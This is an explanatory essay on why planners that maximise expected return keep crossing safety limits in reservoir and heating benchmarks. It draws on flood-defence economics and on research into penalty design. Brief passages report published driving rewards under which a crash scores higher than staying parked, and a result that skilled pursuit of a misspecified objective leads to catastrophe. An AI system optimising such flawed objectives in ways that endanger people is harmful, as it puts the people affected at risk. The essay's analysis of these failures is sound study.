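# Why planners that maximise expected return fail near safety limits: overflow, temperature thresholds and penalties for violation

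## Controlling a system with random disturbances and limits

A planner is a computer program that uses a model of a system to choose actions for it over time, such as how much water to release from a reservoir each day or how much warm air to send into a room. Weather and other chance events disturb such systems, so the same actions can turn out well one week and badly the next. Most planners handle this by choosing the actions with the best average result. Many of these systems also have a *limit* that they should not cross, such as the water level above which a reservoir floods land or the temperature below which a room is too cold to use. The actions that are best on average may keep the system so close to its limit that ordinary disturbances repeatedly push it across.

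*A Distributional Framework for Risk-Sensitive End-to-End Planning in Continuous MDPs* (Patton, Jeong and colleagues, 2022 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence) attributes the danger to rare disasters, which an average can underrepresent. A penalty too small for the damage also has much the same effect, as does a faulty search that never finds the rare bad outcomes. Telling these causes apart takes some mathematics, and the example of a single reservoir is enough to introduce most of it.

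### One reservoir

Every morning an operator reads the level of a reservoir, which holds 50 units of water on the first day, and decides how much to release before the next morning. The level is the *state* of the system and the release is the *action*. Meanwhile rain and streams bring in an amount that the operator cannot know beforehand, the *random disturbance*. The *transition* is the rule that gives the next state:

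next level = level − release + inflow

The operator should keep the level between 20 and 100 units. Crossing either limit is a *violation*. Each morning, a violation brings a *penalty* of 4 points for every unit above 100 or 1 point for every unit below 20. The *reward* for a day is the negative of that day's penalty, so it is at most zero. The *horizon* is the number of days the operator plans for, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over one run.

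Inflow in this example follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 units a day. Large inflows are rare, but they have no upper limit. The probability of more than x units in a day is e^(−x/10).

- The *expectation* is the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability; here it is 10 units.
- The *variance* is the expected squared distance from the expectation; here it is 100, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 10.
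- The *quantile* at 95 per cent is the value that the quantity stays at or below with a probability of 95 per cent; here it is about 30 units.

The 99 per cent quantile of daily inflow is about 46 units. A few very wet days pull the mean up, so inflow is below its mean on 63 days in 100. An operator who prepares for the average day is therefore slightly too cautious on most days and badly unprepared for the occasional very wet one.

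A *Markov decision process*, in the form that Patton and colleagues use, consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition p(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a) and a starting state s₀. The transition gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Whether this holds for a reservoir model depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If rain comes in spells, today's water level alone does not determine the probabilities for tomorrow's, so the modeller has to add recent rainfall to the state.

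Over a horizon of H steps the return is

Z = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

and a *risk-neutral planner* ranks plans by the expected return E[Z] alone. Low, Kumar and Sanner (2022), in *Sample-efficient Iterative Lower Bound Optimization of Deep Reactive Policies for Planning*, also define the process for problems without an end, where each later reward counts for a little less. Over a fixed horizon all rewards count equally.

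The return is random because the inflows are random. A *scenario* is one complete sequence of inflows. Given a scenario and a list of releases, a planner can compute the return with simple arithmetic. It can therefore estimate E[Z] by drawing many scenarios, computing the return of those releases in each and taking the average. The same returns also give estimates of the variance and of any quantile. Patton and colleagues use this method, writing the transition as a fixed function of state, action and disturbance so that the disturbance is the only source of randomness.

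### Plans and policies

An operator can prepare for the coming days in two ways. An *open-loop plan*, also called a straight-line plan, is a list of actions fixed in advance, such as releasing 10 units every day to match the average inflow. A *policy* is a rule for choosing each action based on the current state, such as "release everything above 50 units". The table shows both over the same four days, with a storm on the second day and more heavy rain on the third.

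| Day | Inflow | Release, fixed plan | Next level, fixed plan | Release, policy | Next level, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 46 | 0 | 56 |
| 2 | 48 | 10 | 84 | 6 | 98 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 104 | 48 | 80 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 106 | 30 | 62 |

The fixed plan ends with two violations and a return of −40, while the policy ends with no violations and a return of zero. The plan releases 10 units on day 3 whether or not a storm came on day 2, because nobody checks the reservoir level after the start. After a storm, the surplus stays in the reservoir and the next wet day adds to it.

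Under the fixed plan, these errors accumulate. The variance of the level grows by 100 every day, so after nine days the standard deviation is 30 units and the chance that the level is above 100 is about 6 per cent. Under the policy, each day's release clears the previous day's surplus, so only the latest inflow matters, and the chance that the level is above 100 on any morning is e^(−5), or about 0.7 per cent. The chance is not zero because no policy can release water before it arrives, so a day with more than 50 units of inflow crosses the limit unless the policy keeps the level lower to begin with. The example also lets the operator release any amount up to the current level. A real outlet has a limited capacity, and with a small outlet the policy loses much of its advantage.

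Patton and colleagues give the example of a helicopter in wind, which could crash if its controller cannot correct for accumulated drift in its position. The best policy that can take account of the date is at least as good as the best plan, because a plan is itself a policy, one that prescribes the same action on a given day whatever the state. In *RAPTOR*, an earlier version of the same work, Patton, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2021) prove the corresponding result for one risk-averse objective. Both results concern the best possible policy. In practice the policy is often a neural network, which has to learn sensible actions for every state it may meet, and a badly trained network can do worse than a simple list of actions.

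Replanning lies between the two. The operator computes a plan, carries out its first action, observes the new state and plans again from there. *pyRDDLGym* (Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2022), a software toolkit that turns written descriptions of such systems into simulators, includes a planner that can work this way. The paper compares the planner to model predictive control, a standard engineering method. Replanning restores the operator's ability to react to a storm, but it requires a new computation at every step. This is trivial for a reservoir with one decision a day but may not be for a helicopter.

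### Five linked reservoirs

The policy in the table released 48 units in one day, which would flood whatever lies below the dam. Operators of real dams face this problem constantly, and research on reservoir operation is much older than the planners discussed here. Papers on planning usually trace their reservoir system to a review of reservoir models that William Yeh published in *Water Resources Research* in 1985. *Scalable Planning with Tensorflow for Hybrid Nonlinear Domains* (Wu, Say and Sanner, 2017) used the reservoir system to test planners, alongside a heating system from work on energy use in buildings.

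In the version of Patton and colleagues there are five reservoirs. Write sᵢ for the level of reservoir i and aᵢⱼ for the water that the planner releases from reservoir i into reservoir j, which must lie downstream of it. The releases from a reservoir cannot add up to more than it holds. With ξ for the rainfall, the next level is

sᵢ′ = sᵢ − (sum of releases aᵢⱼ to reservoirs downstream) + (sum of releases aⱼᵢ from reservoirs upstream) + ξ

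Rainfall follows an exponential distribution, as in the single reservoir. The equation uses one symbol, ξ, for all five reservoirs, which read literally would mean that the same amount of rain falls on each. But the paper's general set-up makes the next levels independent of one another given the current levels and releases, which requires a separate draw for each reservoir. The difference matters for safety because a storm that hits all five at once can leave no reservoir with room for the excess water.

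Each reservoir has a safe band from lᵢ to uᵢ, and the reward for a step is the sum over the five reservoirs of

- −Pᵤ × (sᵢ − uᵢ) if the level is at or above the upper limit uᵢ,
- −Pₗ × (lᵢ − sᵢ) if the level is at or below the lower limit lᵢ,
- 0 in between.

The weight Pᵤ is larger than Pₗ because overflow can cause costly flooding, whereas an operator can often make up a shortage from another source. All levels within the band earn the same reward, so there is no bonus for holding more water and no penalty for coming close to a limit. Controlling the five linked reservoirs is harder than controlling five separate ones because water released to protect an upper reservoir raises the level of the next one down. In the 2021 version of the work, a run lasts 50 steps.

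### Five heated rooms

The second system is a house with five rooms, and a run lasts 125 steps. The state is the temperature sᵢ of each room. The action aᵢ, which cannot be negative, is the volume of heated air that the planner sends into it. Write T for the target temperature of a room, L for the lowest acceptable temperature and K for a fixed penalty. The reward for each room is

- −|sᵢ − T| − aᵢ if the temperature is above L,
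- −|sᵢ − T| − aᵢ − K if the temperature is at or below L.

The first term penalises distance from the target in either direction, and the second penalises heating. Patton and colleagues set the target close to L to save on heating. A room warmer than the target is safer, but it needs more heating and is further from the target, so both terms favour temperatures closer to the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a room's temperature is normally distributed around its target with a standard deviation of half a degree, and that the target is half a degree above L. The room is then too cold in about one step in six, or about 20 times in a run of 125 steps, even though its average temperature is exactly on target.

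The next temperature of a room is

sᵢ′ = sᵢ + aᵢ × (C − sᵢ) + (sum over adjacent rooms j of (sⱼ − sᵢ)³ / ρᵢⱼ) + O + noise

where C is the temperature of the heated air, ρᵢⱼ the thermal resistance between two rooms and O the mean outdoor temperature. The noise has three sources, all normally distributed: the outdoor temperature, the volume of air that reaches the room, and the exchange of heat between rooms. The equation adds the outdoor temperature itself, which is odd as physics, since the heat a room loses depends on the difference between indoors and outdoors. The 2017 model of Wu and colleagues uses that difference. For the study of limits the flaw is minor, because what counts is that random shocks move the temperature around a threshold.

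### A penalty that grows and a penalty that jumps

The penalty for a violation differs between the two systems. In the reservoirs, it starts from zero at the limit and grows in proportion to the distance beyond it, so a level ten units too high gets ten times the penalty of a level one unit too high. In the rooms, the penalty jumps from zero to K at the threshold. K is the same whether a room is a hundredth of a degree too cold or five degrees too cold, so the total penalties differ only by the mild penalty for distance from the target.

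In an average, the growing penalty contributes its weight times the *expected excess* beyond the limit, and the fixed penalty contributes K times the *probability* of a violation. In the single-reservoir example, if y units remain after the day's release, the chance of ending above 100 is e^(−(100−y)/10), and the expected excess is 10 times that chance. At 4 points a unit, the growing penalty therefore has the same expected value for that day as a fixed penalty of 40 points, whatever the value of y. A risk-neutral planner that looks one day ahead would rank the possible releases identically under either penalty. The penalties for individual overflows still differ, because the fixed penalty is always 40 points, whereas the growing penalty exceeds 120 points in about one overflow in twenty.

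This equality holds only for the exponential distribution, and researchers model the inflow differently. Low and colleagues use 20 reservoirs with gamma-distributed randomness. *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (Aroosh and Taitler, 2026) uses the absolute value of a normally distributed number. With the same mean of 10 units, a day with more than 50 units of inflow would be about a hundred times rarer under this distribution than under the exponential.

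In *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models*, Wu, Say and Sanner (2019) replaced the penalty jump in their earlier reservoir system with a growing penalty. By 2026, the penalty in the room system no longer had a jump either.

| Version | Year | Reservoir penalty | Room penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2017 | Jumps: 5 points below the band, 100 above | Distance from target only, no threshold |
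| Wu and colleagues | 2019 | Grows in proportion to distance outside the band | Grows in proportion to distance outside the range |
| Patton and colleagues | 2022 | Grows in proportion, overflow weighted more | Jumps by a fixed amount below the threshold |
| Aroosh and Taitler | 2026 | Grows in proportion, with an extra charge for water over the rim | Grows with the square of the distance, in occupied rooms only |

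Both systems are still used as benchmarks for comparing planners. Reservoir control was among the final problems in the *Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track* of the 2023 International Planning Competition (IPC). According to ICAPS's *Introduction to MDP Modeling and Interaction via RDDL and pyRDDLGym* (2023), that competition and its predecessors of 2011, 2014 and 2018 all used RDDL, a language for describing Markov decision processes. Aroosh and Taitler ran their planner on networks of up to 30 reservoirs and buildings of up to 20 zones. Since the penalty in "reservoir control" is a jump in one paper and a slope in another, a safety result for one version does not necessarily hold for the other.

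## What a planner that maximises expected return does near a limit

A risk-neutral planner ranks plans only by their expected return, E[Z], so it has no preference between two plans with equal expectations. It weights each possible return by its probability but ignores how widely the returns spread around the average. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that always earns 5 points with a gamble that earns 11 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 5.5 points, so a risk-neutral planner takes it. Such a planner also treats a certain loss of 100 points as equal to a 1 per cent chance of losing 10,000.

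### The level the planner chooses

In this version of the single-reservoir example, the lower limit is 60 units instead of 20, and the penalty for each unit above 100 is 10 points instead of 4. The penalty for each unit of shortage is still 1 point. Each day the planner releases water until the level is x, and the next morning's level is x plus the inflow, which has the same exponential distribution as before. Inflow cannot be negative, so once the reservoir has filled to x, the planner can always return to x by releasing water. Today's choice therefore never restricts tomorrow's, so the best long-run policy is to repeat the best choice for a single day.

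Suppose the planner holds slightly more water. On a day that ends in overflow, each extra unit costs 10 points, and on a day that ends in shortage it saves 1 point. On all other days it changes nothing. The expected cost is lowest where the two effects balance:

10 × P(overflow) = 1 × P(shortage)

For exponential inflow this becomes

10 × e^(−(100−x)/10) = 1 − e^(−(60−x)/10)

and the solution is x = −10 × ln(10e^(−10) + e^(−6)), or about 58.3 units. The probability of overflow is then 1.55 per cent a day and the probability of shortage ten times that, 15.5 per cent. The planner leaves room for about four days of average inflow, which hardly looks reckless. It also holds the water just below the lower limit and relies on the day's inflow to lift it into the safe band.

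| Level x before inflow | Overflow probability per day | Shortage probability per day | Average size of an overflow | Expected cost per day | Chance of an overflow in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.83% | 0% | 10 units | 1.83 points | 84% |
| 58.3 | 1.55% | 15.5% | 10 units | 1.68 points | 79% |
| 50 | 0.67% | 63% | 10 units | 4.35 points | 49% |
| 40 | 0.25% | 86% | 10 units | 11.60 points | 22% |

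The average size of an overflow is the same in every row because the inflow is exponentially distributed. When inflow exceeds the room in the reservoir, the surplus also follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 units, however much room there was. The planner can therefore make overflows less frequent, but not smaller on average. Every 23 units of extra room make them ten times rarer. With normally distributed inflow, extra room also makes the remaining overflows smaller on average, while with some heavier-tailed distributions it makes them larger.

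The balance condition also gives the overflow probability for any other ratio r of the overflow penalty to the shortage penalty. The probability is 1/(r + e⁴), or about 1/(r + 54.6), where the 4 is the width of the safe band divided by the mean inflow. With no penalty for overflow, a planner that held 60 units would avoid every shortage but would overflow on 1.83 per cent of days. The penalty of 10 points a unit reduces this only to 1.55 per cent.

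Engineers have used this kind of calculation for decades. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, applied it to the height of Dutch dikes after the flood of February 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people. A higher dike costs more to build but lowers expected flood losses, and the best height is where the last centimetre costs as much as it saves in those losses. High tides at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 closely followed an exponential distribution, so the mathematics of his dike problem is nearly the same as that of the reservoir.

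### Rare on one day, likely over a season

If each day has an independent probability p of overflow, the chance of at least one overflow in n days is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1.55 per cent a day, this chance passes one half on day 45 and reaches 79 per cent after 100 days. A 100-day season has 1.55 overflows on average, and they account for 155 points of the season's expected loss of 168.

In a real catchment, the days are not independent. When heavy rain comes in spells, overflows cluster, so more seasons have none and some have several. A risk-neutral planner ranks clustered and independent overflows equally if the expected total is the same.

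A violation can remain unlikely even over a long run. *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014) reports that the cost-benefit analysis of the 1950s led to a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year for Central Holland, the richest and most populous part of the country. At that rate, the chance of exceeding the standard in a century is about 1 per cent. The objective is the same as in the reservoir example, but the losses from a flood are enormous relative to the cost of preventing them.

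### The argument that this is a failure

The complaint against the risk-neutral planner consists of four premises and a conclusion:

- The planner ranks plans by expected return alone.
- The plan with the highest expected return crosses the limit on some days, because further safety would cost more than it saves on average.
- The system runs for long enough that a crossing is likely.
- A crossing does harm that the expected penalty fails to capture.
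- The planner therefore selects a plan that its owner, knowing all this, would reject.

Only the claim about harm is in dispute, because the rest follows from the definition and the arithmetic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the claim by arguing that a violation may be rare but catastrophic, may be unacceptable even while a system is still learning, and may be impossible to represent with a smooth penalty. Its examples include a drone that achieves high throughput by flying too close to obstacles. Rarity alone proves little, since an average does count a rare catastrophe, as its probability times the penalty assigned to it. Anyone making the claim must also explain why that product is the wrong number to use.

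### When the average is the right guide

The defence of risk neutrality assumes that the penalty accurately reflects the harm, that harms add up, and that the owner experiences the average of many runs. When all three conditions hold, the planner with the highest expected return will almost certainly do best in total, and extra caution is wasteful.

In the reservoir example, the average loss for one season at x = 58.3 is 168 points, with a standard deviation of about 175, so the loss in a single season is close to unpredictable. For an owner of 100 such reservoirs in separate catchments, the average loss per reservoir is still expected to be 168 points, but its standard deviation is only 17.5. Holding 50 units instead would mean a loss of 435 points per season, a difference this owner would notice every year.

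Even the owner of a single reservoir would rarely gain by lowering its level from 58.3 to 50. The change saves at most 83 points per overflow but adds about 354 points of shortage in an average season. The lower level usually scores better only in seasons with at least five overflows, which are about 2 in 100. Anyone who accepts these penalties and still wants the lower level must care a great deal about the worst few seasons. Most people who object to the overflows probably think the penalty for them is too small.

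A planner that maximises expected return also takes into account that potential losses grow over time. CPB's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (2009) corrects Van Dantzig's solution, in which each round of dike-building restored the same flood probability. In a growing economy, a flood destroys more each decade. Under some conditions, the optimal strategy keeps the expected yearly loss within a fixed range, so the probability of flooding has to fall.

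Setting flood standards by expected cost does, however, give people unequal protection. In two of the areas Kind studied, a flood in 2050 would cause more than €70 billion of damage. In one, near Rotterdam, reducing the flood probability tenfold costs €348 million, and the optimal standard is 1 in 13,700 a year. In the other, which has very long dikes, the same reduction costs €850 million, and the optimal standard is 1 in 2,700 a year. People in the second area would face five times the risk because protecting them costs more. Whether that is a flaw depends on what one thinks a government owes its citizens, which a calculation of expected cost cannot determine.

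### Irreversible damage

Van Dantzig's formula assumes that workers repair a broken dike within the year and that each flood is a separate loss. He doubted this, because a flood might be so severe that nobody could reclaim the land, and a larger flood leaves fewer resources for housing people and rebuilding. He expected the loss to jump sharply at some unknown size of flood, beyond which simply adding up losses no longer works.

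In the reservoir, the first overflow occurs after about 65 days on average. Suppose it destroys the dam and ends the run. Because every daily reward is zero or negative, ending early improves the return, so the planner would favour losing the dam unless the designer adds a penalty for its loss. With that penalty, a risk-neutral planner weighs the loss like any other. Irreversible damage is therefore an objection to adding up only daily penalties, and it is an objection to averaging over outcomes only if the owner thinks no finite penalty would be large enough.

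### A flood at the wrong price

Some of the harm from a flood has no market price. Van Dantzig found no defensible figure for human lives and proposed multiplying the material damage by a factor that the responsible authorities would choose. In one calculation he used a factor of 2. Kind used survey-based values of about €7 million for a statistical life, €100,000 for a serious injury and €2,500 for the distress of an evacuated person. Harms without a market price came to about 30 per cent of total damage.

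How much an omission of that size matters depends on the system. In Van Dantzig's formula the optimal flood probability is inversely proportional to the damage, so leaving out 30 per cent of the damage makes floods over 40 per cent more likely. In the reservoir, moderate errors in the penalty hardly change what the planner does. Correcting the same omission would raise the overflow penalty from 10 points to 14.3, but would lower the optimal overflow probability only from 1.55 per cent to 1.45.

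Some published penalties are wrong by far more than that. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined rewards used to train self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could compute the returns of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked, and seven gave the crash the higher return.

They also calculated how much crash risk each reward tolerates. If p is the probability of arriving safely, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

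return(parked) = p × return(arrival) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

If a reward gives 1 point for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −9 for a crash, the planner breaks even at a 90% chance of arriving safely, so it would set off even if nearly one trip in ten ended in a crash. Under even the strictest of nine published rewards, a planner would choose to drive a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. Real-world safety is the wrong standard for only one of the nine, which came from a racing game.

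A reservoir operator can run a similar check. The average overflow carries a penalty of 100 points, the same as 100 units of shortage. If the people who live below the dam would not accept an average overflow to prevent 100 units of shortage, the penalty is too low.

### One dam and the people below it

A city with a single dam cannot average its losses over a hundred reservoirs. Van Dantzig also raised the doubt that society may face too few comparable risks for an expectation to be a suitable basis for its choices. The best-known answer comes from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind, who argued in 1970 that a government can spread a risk over people instead of projects. If millions of taxpayers share one loss, each bears almost nothing. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes them as writing that "the government should ignore uncertainty in evaluating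 public investments".

The result needs strong conditions. In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, Foldes and Rees (1977) list several, including that the government takes all the benefits and pays all the costs, that the project's returns are independent of people's other income, and that each person's share shrinks towards zero as the population grows. They conclude that these conditions hold only in extremely restricted circumstances. One of their exceptions is a project whose effects fall on a small group, as they usually do below a dam. BITRE, an Australian government research bureau, accepts in its guidance that purely random risk should largely cancel out over many people and projects, but calls for explicit adjustments where one project strongly affects a few individuals.

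Kind's analysis can be used to estimate how large the adjustment should be. It assumes that a flood costs a household half of its consumption and that the government compensates 75 per cent of the loss. Under Kind's utility function (isoelastic, with a relative risk aversion of 4), a rare loss of a share l of consumption is as bad for the household as an expected loss of ((1 − l)^(−3) − 1)/3. After compensation, the household loses 12.5 per cent of its consumption, and the extra value of avoiding the risk is 8 per cent of the material damage. This extra value rises to 41 per cent if the government compensates only half of the loss, and the same formula gives about 370 per cent if households receive nothing.

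Dutch law does not guarantee any particular level of compensation, so the case for risk neutrality depends on a promise to pay the victims, which a planner cannot make.

### A misjudged inflow

These calculations all assume that the probabilities are known. Suppose the mean inflow is really 12 units a day but the planner still assumes 10. At x = 58.3, the overflow probability is 3.1 per cent a day, twice what the planner predicts, and the chance of an overflow in 100 days is 96 per cent. A risk-neutral planner with the correct mean would hold 56.3 units and still overflow on 2.6 per cent of days, so most of the additional risk comes from the higher inflow rather than the error in the chosen level. The greater danger is that the owner approved the plan based on a false probability.

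Van Dantzig's distribution may have underestimated the chance of extreme floods, because the highest floods on record lay above the line that fitted the ordinary ones. This suggested that they came from a different type of storm. When his colleagues analysed such storms separately, the extra height that halves the flood probability rose from 21 to 25 centimetres. An extra 2.1 metres of dike would then make floods about 340 times rarer, rather than about 1,000 times. Van Dantzig therefore also computed the height using the worst plausible value of every constant, which gave 6.73 metres, and judged 6 metres sufficient.

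The model of failure can also be wrong. TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a teaching version of the dike problem, counts only floods in which water flows over the dike. Dikes also fail through piping, in which water seeps underneath and carries soil away. Partly because engineers had underestimated piping, Kind's estimates of actual flood probabilities are on average two to five times higher than the legal standards imply.

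Misjudging probabilities is a separate problem from risk neutrality. *Risk-Constrained Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues, 2020) points out that rare large shocks can still hit a controller whose model is perfect, and that a controller with a poor model needs protection against its own errors even if the disturbances are mild.

### The objective, the penalty or the optimiser

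When a planner keeps crossing a limit, the cause may be its objective, its penalty or its search for the best plan. People often confuse these causes because the behaviour looks the same in each case.

Tsiamis and colleagues give an example in which the failure comes from the objective alone. A flying robot moves along a line and tries to stay at zero. At each step, with probability 1/β, a gust pushes it β units to one side. The cost is the squared distance from zero. The risk-neutral controller pushes the robot one unit in the opposite direction to cancel the average gust, whether β is 3 or 3,000. The expected squared distance depends only on the mean and variance of the position, and the controller can shift the mean but cannot change the variance of the gusts.

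With β = 100, the robot sits at −1 almost all the time, but about once in 100 steps a gust pushes it to 99. The most cautious controller in the paper aims for −50, so that a gust takes it only to 50. This nearly halves the worst displacement but raises the average squared distance from 99 to 2,500. A controller that aims between −1 and −50 raises that average by less.

Risk aversion can also mean holding more water. *Discrete-time risk-aware optimal switching with non-adapted costs* (2019) models a hydropower producer that pays a penalty for delivering less electricity than promised. The risk-neutral producer keeps the reservoir at an intermediate level on average, while risk-averse producers with the same penalties first sell less and let the water rise.

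A better optimiser does not correct wrong penalties. A perfect search would only bring the reservoir planner closer to 58.3. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a much stronger result for AI systems with a fixed, misspecified objective in complex environments. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe results from great skill in pursuing the objective.

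An optimiser can also miss the plan that scores highest on its own objective. In a navigation test by Patton and colleagues, the planner for CVaR, an objective that counts only the worst outcomes, achieved a higher average return than the risk-neutral planner. The true risk-neutral optimum has the highest possible expected return, so the risk-neutral planner had almost certainly missed it. Sampling can cause such misses. At x = 58.3, a sample of 50 days has a 46 per cent chance of containing no overflow.

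Designers usually set rewards by trial and error, which suits the penalty to the optimiser they are using at the time. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward this way until the learned driving looked satisfactory. A harsh crash penalty can teach a poor driver never to move, so designers have a reason to keep it low, and it may then be far too low for a better driver.

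Separating the penalty from the objective is harder, because changing either can produce the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that any fixed rule that picks one definite action in each state is optimal under some reward. In the reservoir, an overflow penalty of about 349 points a unit would make 40 units the best level for a risk-neutral planner. Tsiamis and colleagues show that their cautious controller is also the risk-neutral solution to a problem with altered penalties, though they add that choosing those penalties in advance is not trivial.

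But matching one policy is easier than matching a whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that no step-by-step rewards can turn the return into an exponential, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the original return. The proof applies to discount factors of at least 0.5 and assumes the rewards must work for every possible sequence of states and actions. Intuitively, a risk-averse planner may accept or refuse the same gamble depending on how much it has already lost, and the present state need not record that loss. If the state records the system's whole history, this obstacle can disappear.

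The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) sets out the conditions under which this is true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that one of these conditions, the independence axiom, excludes risk-sensitive goals. The axiom requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble. This excludes only some forms of risk aversion. For example, an exponential utility can express risk aversion and satisfies the axiom, but it cannot, in general, be written as a sum of daily rewards.

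An owner can check the optimiser, the penalty and the objective, in that order. If a more thorough search finds a plan with a higher expected return and fewer violations, the optimiser was at fault. If the search is sound but the people affected reject the trade-offs that the penalty implies, the penalty is wrong. If they accept every trade-off between outcomes that are certain but still reject the plan because of its worst seasons, the objective has to change.

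## Choosing the shape and size of a penalty

A risk-neutral planner responds only to the average penalty, so how the penalty grows with the size of the violation determines what the planner tries to reduce. The *excess*, z, is the number of units by which the level ends up above the limit, and it is 0 when there is no violation.

- A *jump penalty* of K, as in the heated rooms, averages K × P(z > 0), so the planner controls only the probability of a violation.
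- A *linear penalty* of c × z, as in the reservoirs, averages c × E[z], so the planner controls the expected excess. Ten violations of one unit count the same as one violation of ten units.
- A *quadratic penalty* is q × z². Its average is q × E[z²], and large excesses usually account for most of it.
- An *exponential penalty* is b × (e^(kz) − 1), which can put even more weight on the largest excesses.

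Suppose a storm leaves 20 units too much water in two linked reservoirs, and the planner can choose how to divide the surplus between them. With a jump penalty it puts all 20 units in one reservoir, because the penalty is K for one violation and 2K for two. With a linear penalty every split has the same penalty, 20c. With a quadratic penalty it puts 10 units in each, for a penalty of 200q instead of 400q, and an exponential penalty also favours the even split. Splitting the water evenly is sensible if doubling an overflow more than doubles the damage, but a mistake if any overflow means evacuating the land below.

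The planner has no such choice in the single reservoir. When inflow is exponentially distributed, an overflow averages 10 units whatever level the planner holds, so each average penalty is a fixed multiple of the overflow probability p.

| Penalty | Average penalty per day | Share of the average from overflows above 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | K × p | 14% |
| Linear | 10c × p | 41% |
| Quadratic | 200q × p | 68% |
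| Exponential, k = 0.08 | 4b × p | 80% |

The planner therefore holds the same 58.3 units under a linear penalty of 10 points a unit, a jump of 100 points, a quadratic penalty with q = 0.5 or this exponential penalty with b = 25. However, if k in the exponential penalty is 0.1 or more, the penalty grows at least as fast as large inflows become rare. Its average is then infinite at every level, so the planner has no basis for preferring one level to another.

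Designers can combine penalty shapes. In the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition for heating and cooling controllers, the penalty for discomfort is linear up to 5 degrees outside a room's comfort band and quadratic beyond that (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026, *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*).

### Raising the overflow penalty to 100

The balance condition for the reservoir gave a daily overflow probability of 1/(r + 54.6), where r is the penalty per unit of overflow divided by the penalty per unit of shortage. Raising the overflow penalty from 10 points to 100 therefore lowers the probability from 1.55 per cent to 0.65 per cent.

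| Overflow penalty per unit | Level before inflow | Overflow probability per day | Chance of an overflow in 100 days | Shortage probability per day | Average shortage per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.3 | 1.55% | 79% | 15.5% | 0.13 units |
| 100 | 49.6 | 0.65% | 48% | 65% | 3.9 units |
| 1,000 | 30.4 | 0.095% | 9% | 95% | 20 units |
| 10,000 | 7.8 | 0.01% | 1% | 99.5% | 42 units |

Raising the penalty tenfold makes overflows only 2.4 times rarer and increases the average shortage about thirtyfold. The chance of an overflow within 100 days is still nearly 50%. The response is weak because changes in r have little effect while r is small compared with the constant 54.6. Once r is far above 54.6, raising the penalty tenfold makes overflows almost ten times rarer, but by then the reservoir is short of water nearly every morning.

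With a penalty of about 22,000 points per unit, the planner empties the reservoir every day. The overflow probability is then 0.0045 per cent, and a larger penalty cannot reduce it because a single day's inflow can exceed 100 units.

### Where the number comes from

Flood engineers derive the penalty from estimates of damage, as Van Dantzig and Kind did for the Dutch dikes. The figure then has a meaning outside the planner, and people can dispute it. But even a well-estimated price per unit may miss part of the harm. Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, model a power grid in which a unit of unmet demand costs 30 times as much as a unit of backup generation. They argue that a higher penalty would still not fully account for extreme outcomes or for shortages in consecutive periods, which can hurt consumers far more. A linear penalty on hourly shortages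 gives the same total whether six of them come in a row or weeks apart.

The alternative is to try a penalty weight, look at the resulting behaviour and adjust. This can be slow when each trial means training a neural network. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints in deep learning, describes a search for the penalty weight that would remove half of a network's parameters. The search took seven training runs.

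A tuned weight may also stop working when conditions change. Suppose the owner of the reservoir will accept an overflow on 1 per cent of days. A penalty of 45.4 points a unit produces exactly this rate. If mean inflow rises from 10 to 12 units and the planner knows it, the same penalty lets the reservoir overflow on 1.4 per cent of days, because keeping extra room now adds more to shortages.

Chen and colleagues measured this effect in buildings. Their controller predicts the next temperature in each zone and picks the cheapest settings. One version had to keep every predicted temperature inside the comfort band where possible, and the other had a linear penalty for leaving the band. Both versions choose the same settings when the penalty weight is above the *shadow price* of comfort, which is the saving in energy and carbon costs from relaxing the comfort requirement by one unit. With a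 lower weight, the penalised version lets rooms get uncomfortable wherever the saving exceeds the penalty.

On the 30 training scenarios, the best penalty weight scored 0.2 per cent better than the strict version. The same weight scored 3.9 per cent worse on 48 new buildings and 11.6 per cent worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price varies with the building and the climate. A lower weight, which had worsened the score by 7.5 per cent in training, made it almost five times as bad on new buildings. A much higher weight matched the strict version everywhere, which suggests choosing a very large weight.

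### When the penalty is very large

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes setting the penalty high enough that every run with a violation scores worse than every run without one. It assumes that once a car is on an unsafe course, a violation becomes inevitable within a fixed number of steps.

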